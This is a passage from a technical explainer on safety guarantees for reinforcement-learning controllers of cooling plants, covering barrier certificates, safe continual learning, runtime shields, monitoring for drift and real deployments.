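The bound's growth may reflect a real risk or a loose certificate. If the score can rise only in a few states that the plant rarely visits, the bound still adds $c$ for every minute, and a better certificate could remove most of the growth. A certificate with $c = 0$ and a starting value below 1 would prove, by Ville's inequality, that the plant has a positive chance of staying safe forever. A plant that is certain to become unsafe eventually therefore can't have such a certificate, and its guarantee can cover only a limited time.

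### Certifying with sampled disturbances

Checking that a score never rises in expectation requires the probabilities of the disturbances, which the designer may not know. Wu and colleagues developed a procedure that uses a sample of disturbances instead and gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

1. Compute a robust invariant set $S$ inside the safe set from the dynamics and the range of possible disturbances.
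2. Draw $M$ independent disturbances $d_1, \dots, d_M$.
3. Search for a function $h$ that is at most 0 at all unsafe states within one step of the safe set, and that grows by a factor $\gamma > 1$ under every sampled disturbance:
$$h(f(x, d_j)) \ge \gamma\, h(x) \quad \text{for every safe } x \text{ outside } S \text{ and every } j$$
4. Choose a threshold $\beta > 0$. The certified region consists of $S$ and the safe states where $h$ is at least $\beta$. If no state reaches the threshold, the procedure certifies nothing beyond $S$.

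As long as $h$ keeps growing, it stays positive, so the plant stays safe. But $h$ can't grow forever, because outside $S$ it never exceeds some maximum $H$. The plant must therefore enter $S$ within

$$K = \lfloor \log_\gamma (H/\beta) \rfloor + 1$$

steps. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and a threshold of two thirds of the maximum, $K$ is 5.

A new disturbance may differ from all the sampled ones and break the growth condition. The theory of sampled constraints limits the probability of this to $\epsilon$ per step, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the sample is large enough:

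$$M \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of adjustable coefficients in $h$. A more flexible function is more likely to fit a sample by chance, so it needs more data. The plant then reaches $S$ safely and stays safe forever with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$.

The guarantee contains two probabilities. The value $\delta$ is the risk that the sample was misleading and the certificate is false. The other risk, $1-(1-\epsilon)^K$, applies to each run even when the certificate is true. If an owner installs the same policy in a hundred identical plants, a misleading sample affects all of them, while bad luck during a run affects only that plant. Drawing new samples until one gives an acceptable certificate increases the risk of relying on a misleading sample. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 20 attempts, the chance that at least one sample was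 misleading can be as high as 2%.

### An example in a disc

In Wu and colleagues' main example, the largest robust invariant set covers only 10% of the disc-shaped safe set from earlier. The disturbances can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but their standard deviation is about 0.07. The worst case therefore almost never happens, so a probabilistic guarantee is possible outside the invariant set.

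With $\epsilon = 0.03$, $\delta = 0.001$ and a polynomial of degree 4, the formula requires 1,528 samples. The procedure first used a separate set of the same size to fix some auxiliary quantities. The computation took 179 seconds, and the certified region covered 86.9% of the disc.

That percentage alone is misleading, because the guarantee weakens towards the edge of the region. It is 97% for states at most one step from the invariant set, 86% for those at most five steps away and 63% for those at most fifteen. Averaged over three repetitions, the guarantee was at least 80% on 43% of the disc and at least 50% on 74% of it. The largest region covered 86% of the disc, so the guarantee was below 50% in its outer part.

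An earlier method by some of the same researchers certified almost the whole disc, but only for a finite period. Its guarantee for $K$ steps is $0.97^K$, which is below 5% after 100 steps. In the newer procedure, $K$ counts only the steps until the plant reaches the invariant set, so the guarantee stops falling at that point.

A cautious owner would want a guarantee above 97%. Guaranteeing 99% from five steps away requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.002 and, for the same polynomial, about 22,900 samples. At one measured disturbance a minute, collecting them takes 16 days, or 32 with the auxiliary set. The extra samples also add constraints to the search, and in Wu and colleagues' tests a smaller $\epsilon$ reduced the largest certified region.

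### What the designer still has to know

The procedure requires the dynamics, including the policy's response in every state, and the exact range of the disturbances, but not their probabilities. The sampled disturbances must be independent draws from the distribution that the plant will face.

A sample of disturbances can't confirm the range the designer assumed for them. Suppose one disturbance in a million is larger than that range allows. A sample of 1,528 has only a 0.15% chance of containing one, but a plant that runs for a year has a 41% chance of encountering one. Neither $\epsilon$ nor $\delta$ accounts for such a disturbance.

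The published implementation works only for polynomial dynamics, so it doesn't directly apply to a plant with a neural-network policy. It also needs a lot of computation when there are many state variables. The largest of the nine test systems had six and took about nine minutes. Those six variables did not affect one another and shared only the disturbance, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a plant in which every temperature affects the next.

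The sample size is manageable for simple functions. A polynomial of degree 2 in 20 variables has 231 coefficients and needs about 16,000 samples at $\epsilon = 0.03$, or 11 days of one-minute data. A polynomial of degree 6 has 230,230 coefficients and needs about 15 million samples, or 29 years of data.

### Certificates that are neural networks

A neural network can represent more complicated certificates and works with dynamics that aren't polynomial. To train one, the designer penalises it at sampled states where it breaks the certificate's conditions. It may still break them between those states, so the trained network is only a candidate until someone checks that the conditions hold everywhere.

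Control barrier functions apply to systems whose controller can still choose its actions. Such a function is positive inside a safe region, and from every state in that region, at least one available action must keep the function from falling too fast. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes checking this condition as the main computational bottleneck. A program can use a verified function to filter a learner's actions, much like a shield.

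Many researchers check certificates with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming both scale poorly as networks get larger. Branch-and-bound methods, which repeatedly split the problem into smaller ones, previously handled only networks built from one simple kind of unit, the ReLU.

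Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small pieces and, on each piece, replace the network with linear functions that lie above and below its output and slopes. If even the lower bound meets the condition, the whole piece passes. Otherwise, the program splits the piece and checks again with tighter bounds. A piece can fail just because the bounds are loose, so a failed check doesn't prove that the certificate is wrong.

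In experiments, this method verified larger networks than the best SMT-based methods did, but the number of state variables remains a problem. Dividing each variable's range into 20 parts gives 400 pieces for two variables, 64 million for six and about $10^{26}$ for twenty. Splitting only the difficult pieces reduces the number, but it still grows exponentially in the worst case.

The method covers deterministic systems that change continuously over time. For a plant with random disturbances and one-minute time steps, the checker must also bound the expected score after the next step, which depends on the distribution of those disturbances.

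*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes enforcing the conditions everywhere as an open challenge. It presents a training method that uses bounds like these to give hard guarantees for systems with continuous random noise. A second method trains on sampled conditions, which scales better but gives only a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

The certificate may also rest on a learned model of the plant. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks for both the dynamics and the barrier function $h$. Their controller simulates many action sequences and discards those that break the condition

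$$\mathbb{E}[h(s_{k+1})] \ge \kappa\, h(s_k)$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. They bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, on the assumption that the condition holds on the real system. The bound depends on $\kappa^K h(s_0)$ for $K$ steps. With $\kappa = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, only 0.004% of the starting value is left, so the bound is close to 100% unless the noise is tiny. This is acceptable for the finite tasks they study, but not for a plant that runs for years.

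Cao and colleagues write that a learned certificate can be wrong because the data don't cover every state, the simulator differs from the real system, or complicated networks are hard to verify. Retraining the certificate on the states where it failed doesn't guarantee that the new version is valid everywhere.

### A "probability one" claim that was false

Published proofs can also be wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extended control barrier functions to systems with continuous random noise. It included a theorem that a system meeting a simple condition would stay safe forever with probability one. In 2023, Clark and two colleagues showed that this theorem was false.

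Let $h$ be the distance to the edge of the safe set, and let $\mu$ be its drift, or expected rate of change. The condition was $\mu \ge -h$. Without noise, this is enough to keep the system from reaching the edge, because a distance that shrinks at a rate proportional to itself approaches zero but never reaches it.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no drift, as the counterexample. The condition becomes $0 \ge -h$, which is true at every safe state, yet the walk eventually crosses zero. If a hall starts 5 degrees below its limit and its temperature follows such a walk, with a standard deviation of 1 degree after one minute, it has about a 52% chance of crossing the limit within an hour and 90% within a day.

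In this example, if the walk stops at the limit, the expected distance from the limit never falls. After a day it is still 5 degrees, because a few runs that have wandered far away balance the many that have hit the limit. A barrier certificate prevents this by using a score that is high where there is danger and can't go below zero, so very safe runs can't offset unsafe ones.

The mistake in the proof was in an induction over time. The proof fixes a level $\theta$ just inside the safe set, splits the run at the times when $h$ crosses that level, and shows that an inequality holds on each interval in turn. This covers the whole run only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely many times, so the crossing times after the start all coincide and the induction never gets past that instant.

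So and colleagues also derived a condition that does guarantee safety with probability one:

$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - h^2\alpha(h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise in $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at $h = 0$. Close to the edge the last term vanishes, so the controller has to push the system away at a rate of about $\sigma^2/h$. With the noise from the example, that rate is 10 degrees a minute at 0.1 degrees from the edge and 100 degrees a minute at 0.01 degrees, which no cooling plant can achieve.

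Even with unlimited power, a system has a positive chance of reaching the edge if the noise is constant and the push grows only like $1/\sqrt{h}$, as So and colleagues show. They cite five papers that had used the original guarantee.

### Questions to ask about a certificate

- Which policy does it cover? Any retraining after the check invalidates the result. If the controller keeps adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during operation, the multiplier has to be part of the certified state.
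- How long does the guarantee last? If the expected score may rise, put the plant's planned life into $B(x_0) + cT$. For a total risk of 1% over 20 years, with a starting value of 0.001, $c$ can be at most about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ per minute.
- How strong is the guarantee for the state in which the plant will start? A large certified region may have a weak guarantee over much of its area.
- Where did the disturbance range come from? Compare it with the worst events in the plant's records, and ask what physically prevents a larger one. Also ask whether the sampled disturbances were independent.
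- Did someone check the conditions at every state, or only at sampled ones? For a neural network, ask for the verification result as well as the training loss.
- If the guarantee has a confidence level, how many samples, settings and policies did the designer try before this one passed?
- Does the certificate promise safety with probability one? Then either the disturbances must have a limit that the controller can always withstand, or the noise must fade near the edge of the safe set. Otherwise the controller needs unlimited power.
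- Do simulated runs agree with it? They can't prove an endless guarantee, but they can expose a false one. If a certificate promises a 99% chance of staying safe and three of 20 runs fail, the chance of so many failures under a true certificate is only about 0.1%.

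## Operating the policy when the system changes

A certificate covers one policy on one plant, but the plant changes as pumps wear, filters clog and the owner adds servers. In the unstable hall from earlier, with disturbances of up to 2.2 degrees, the controller can hold the temperature within 4 degrees of the target forever. If wear reduces its maximum cooling and heating power by 10%, this invariant interval shrinks to ±2.5 degrees. Once the loss exceeds 12%, there is no invariant interval, and random disturbances will eventually push the temperature out of its safe range.

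The temperature log would hardly change. Even after a 15% loss, a hall that starts on target would leave the range only after at least twelve minutes of near-maximal disturbances in the same direction. An operator who looks only at temperatures would see a normal plant, although its certificate is no longer valid.

Continued learning doesn't automatically solve this, because many learners pool all their data. Suppose a learner has recorded 100,000 normal minutes in economy mode, and 1% of them led to a hot minute. If wear doubles that chance, another week of data raises the pooled estimate only to about 1.09%. Discarding old data lets the estimate change faster, but a learner that discards last summer's data has to learn about summer again.

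### Robots that lose a leg

Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning while their environment changes. Its best-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier skills after learning something new. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) tested such agents with an added safety limit in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*.

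The experiments used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Every million steps, the robot either lost legs or regained the missing ones. HalfCheetah lost its front or back leg, and Ant lost both front legs or both back legs. Each run lasted eight million steps, and the robot was intact for half of them. The reward grew with distance traveled, and the robot incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit.

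They compared three methods with five random seeds each. CPO, the constrained trust-region method mentioned earlier, has no mechanism for remembering. The second method adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to the standard algorithm PPO. EWC estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ of the policy network mattered for an earlier task and adds a penalty for changing it:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

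Here $\theta_i^*$ is the weight at the end of the earlier task, $F_i$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The third method, Safe EWC, also subtracts 5 times the cost from the reward.

The table gives the results for the intact cheetah. The cost is the total during training divided by the number of periods the robot spent intact, including the first.

| Method | Cost | Reward lost on returning to the task | Final reward |
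|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 46.6% | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26.1% | 4,690 |
| Safe EWC | 680 | 19.6% | 2,693 |

CPO mostly kept to the speed limit but lost the ability to run. PPO with EWC retained more of that ability but ignored the limit. Safe EWC did well on both counts. Without its front leg, the cheetah had a cost of 17 with Safe EWC and 630 with CPO, but Coursey and colleagues attribute the lower cost to slower movement.

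A fixed penalty also has to suit every condition the system will meet. For the toy cooling plant, the right penalty per hot minute is \$74 with a good pump and \$61.50 with the worn one. If the penalty stayed at \$74 after the pump wore out, the best policy would be to run boost mode permanently, which saves nothing.

### Adapting, remembering and staying safe

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2026) extended the comparison to eight methods and added a robot arm. The arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. The cost was the mug's tilt in degrees. The task changed every two million steps, and the sequence ran twice.

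PPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and CPPO-PID adjusts that multiplier with a more responsive feedback rule. Experience replay mixes old data into each update. CF-EWC is a version of EWC that protects weights less when they are associated with costly behaviour. Forgetting is how much reward or success the agent has lost when it returns to a task, divided by the range over which it had improved.

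| Method | Cheetah: final reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
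| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

No method did well on everything. On the arm, the methods with low costs almost never completed their tasks. The arm's costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, with standard deviations often larger than the means, so small differences in that column aren't very informative.

The conflict arises because adaptation, memory and safe behaviour all depend on the same network weights. Adapting to a broken leg requires changing those weights, but remembering how to control the intact robot requires keeping them. EWC also adds a new penalty on weight changes after every task, so a plant controller that treated each season or repair as a new task would become harder and harder to retrain.

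Even when the safety rule stayed the same, the policy didn't reliably keep following it after the task changed. CPO tipped the mug much more often for a while after the arm switched from the faucet task to the button task, and again when the button task returned later. Safe EWC had no such spike, but it rarely completed the task.

In another experiment, Coursey and colleagues moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the violations returned. They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but the printed results are identical, to the last digit, to those for PPO with EWC and no penalty. A likely explanation is that a cost already incurred is a constant, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

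The cooling plant would be harder than the experiments in some ways. The researchers told the learners when each task changed, whereas a filter clogs gradually. The experiments were also divided into episodes, while the plant runs continuously. Finally, a robot that has forgotten how to run stays below the speed limit because it is slow, but a controller that has forgotten how to cool would let the plant overheat.

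### From a budget to a limit for each step

Two papers from May 2026 put a safety layer around a learned policy instead of relying on the policy to adapt. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a cost budget into a limit on each action. If $R_t$ is the remaining budget and the run ends at step $T$, an action may cost at most

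$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g_t$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $g_t$ is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks in dense or quickly changing traffic. If the proposed action would cost more, a fallback action replaces it. The method, called CPSS, assumes that an affordable fallback always exists.

The published budget theorem requires the limits $\tau_t$ to add up to no more than the budget. Their sum often exceeds the budget because unspent budget is counted again at every later step. The conclusion still holds because no single action may incur a cost greater than the remaining budget.

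CPSS needs a final step, because a finite budget spread evenly over an endless run would allow zero cost per step. The owner of the cooling plant could set a yearly budget of 5,256 hot minutes, but this would work badly if each minute's cost were either 0 or 1. The limit on each minute's cost would start at 0.01, so the shield would reject every action that leads to a hot minute. If the plant stayed cool, that limit would rise to about 1 by the last 3.65 days of the year, and the plant could then stay hot until the year ended. A cost that rises gradually as the plant nears its maximum temperature would suit CPSS better. In the driving tests, the cost was based on the distance to other vehicles.

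Those tests covered four simulated driving tasks with traffic that changed to varying degrees. CPSS reduced the average collision rate to 0.69%, from 8.22% for the same policy without a shield. In the most changeable traffic on the merging task, the rate fell only from 2.54% to 1.98%. But some of the unshielded collision rates reported for that task have the same digits as minimum distances in the paper's tables. Rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 appear next to distances of 12.31 and 19.92 in the same conditions, and the 2.54% rate, listed as 0.0254, matches a distance of 25.41. At least one table probably contains copying errors, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

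The companion method LILAC+ also tries to anticipate change. In Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, the safety layer predicts future conditions and calculates the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{speed of adaptation that the forecast requires}}{\text{speed that the system has managed before}}$$

Suppose server load will grow by 3% a day, and the cooling controller has previously handled growth of 2% a day without using its fallback. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means conditions may change faster than the controller can adapt, so LILAC+ tightens its limits.

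On the merging task, an unconstrained policy averaged 165.10 violations, compared with 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. Average rewards were 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70, respectively. Most of the safety gain therefore came from having constraints, and the adaptive part removed about three more violations and lowered reward by 8%. LILAC+ also read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A plant has no equivalent reading for pump wear, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when it has to detect the change itself.

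### What to monitor

Operators often report the average violation rate since start-up, which becomes less sensitive every day. Suppose the cooling plant has no hot minutes in its first year and is then hot for a full day. The average becomes

$$\frac{1{,}440}{525{,}600 + 1{,}440} \approx 0.27\%$$

This is only 0.27 percentage points higher than before and well below the 1% limit. The plant could stay hot for 3.7 days before the average reached 1%. After ten clean years, it could stay hot for 37 days. A moving window reacts much faster, since one hot day raises a 30-day average to 3.3% and a one-day average to 100%.

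An operator should watch a short window for sudden faults and a long one for wear. Under its best policy, the toy plant is hot for about 101 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of about 15. The worn pump adds about 20 minutes a week, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single week. Over 12 weeks the excess grows to about 244 minutes, while the standard deviation of the total is only 53, so the wear is obvious.

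| Signal | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate in a moving window | The toy plant is hot for 250 minutes in a week instead of about 101 | A sudden fault or a jump in load |
| Longest unbroken violation | A 20-minute hot spell, which the toy plant's model predicts about once in 7,000 years | The plant no longer recovers as the model assumes |
| Drift in the Lagrange multiplier | The price per hot minute rises by \$3.40 a week for months | The policy may no longer be able to meet the limit at any price |
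| Frequency of backup use | The backup policy takes over 20 times a day instead of five, with no hot minutes | The safety margin is shrinking |
| Disturbance outside the certified range | A disturbance of 2.5 degrees in a hall certified for 2.2 | The certificate's assumptions are false |

In the multiplier example, the toy plant's boost mode turns a normal minute hot with probability 0.008 instead of 0.002. Even running boost mode permanently then gives about 135 hot minutes a week. With the earlier rule of 10 cents per excess minute, the price never stops rising. Retraining can't fix this, so the owner has to repair the plant or change the limit.

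The first three signals appear only after the plant has overheated, or at least while it is overheating. Backup use and disturbances can give a warning before that. To measure a disturbance, the operator subtracts the model's prediction from the next reading:

$$d_t = x_{t+1} - (a x_t + u_t)$$

If the model predicts that the hall will be at its target temperature and it is 2.5 degrees above, the disturbance is 2.5 degrees. The cause could be a jump in load, a weak chiller or a faulty sensor. Errors that are usually in the same direction suggest a change in the plant rather than chance.

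If a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, the log would show no hot minutes, the multiplier would fall and the backup policy wouldn't activate, while the controller saved more and more electricity by letting the hall overheat. The monitor therefore needs at least one sensor that the controller doesn't use.

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it, most obviously by handing control to the backup policy. The backup also needs testing on the changed plant, because the change that invalidated the main policy's guarantee may have invalidated the backup's too.

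### Approving one update after another

Retraining adapts the policy to wear, but each new policy needs its own approval. If an owner retrains daily and each safety test has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the tests could let through up to 3.65 unsafe policies a year on average. Keeping the chance of any wrong approval below 1% over ten years requires an error rate of about 2.7 in a million per test. To rule out a failure risk of 1% per run, each policy would then need 1,275 clean test runs, compared with 459 at the 1% error rate.

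*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses this problem for policies tested partly in simulation. Its method, Dejavu, met its requirement for the whole sequence of updates in every test environment and earned more reward than the other safe methods. According to the paper, CPO limits only the size of the violation at each update, so in theory every policy in the sequence could break the limit. The approval may require more real data when the simulator is less accurate.

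Researchers have proposed similar checks for data centres. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes testing candidate policies on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the facility, and replacing unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes a planned "shadow mode", in which the learned policy reads live data and the software logs its decisions without applying them, while the existing system runs the plant. Shadow mode carries no risk, but it can't show what states the plant would have reached under the new policy.

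### Learned control of real cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a live system in detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested it on a university's chiller plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, subject to 24 limits on future sensor readings.

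1. Each day, the system retrained a group of neural networks on all the data so far. The networks predicted energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach within a set period.
2. At each step, the controller sampled 100,000 actions that respected the fixed limits on its settings.
3. It discarded every action for which $\mu + \alpha\sigma$ exceeded a sensor limit, where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ measures their disagreement and $\alpha$ sets the level of caution.
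4. It usually picked the remaining action with the best cautious estimate of energy use, and occasionally explored.
5. The building management system checked the action and could change it before passing it on.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the existing controller took over when no safe action remained. Disagreement between networks is an imperfect safety margin because networks trained on the same data can all make the same error.

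To compare energy use fairly, the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one. The learned controller saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other, and Luo and colleagues report that it satisfied the system's constraints. But the rule-based controller could regularly undo any harm the learned one caused, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the learned controller would perform over months of uninterrupted use.

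Google's own data centres have run learned control for longer. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Both the cloud software and the local control system checked each action against safety rules, and operators could return to the on-site rules at any time. The system was also restricted to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. The announcement gives no violation rate. The economics survey doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues say its core algorithm is similar to theirs.

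Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on recorded data and used it to control air-cooling units in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limit. However, if violations occur at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 13 a year.

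The safeguards reported for cooling plants are cautious predictions, fixed limits, independent checks and an older controller kept as a backup. No published deployment on such a plant appears to rely on a robust invariant set, a barrier certificate or a proven limit on cumulative violation. Luo and colleagues say they found it impossible to guarantee that future sensor readings would stay within hard limits. They designed their controller to keep readings within those limits if its predictions were correct, and made manual adjustments when necessary.
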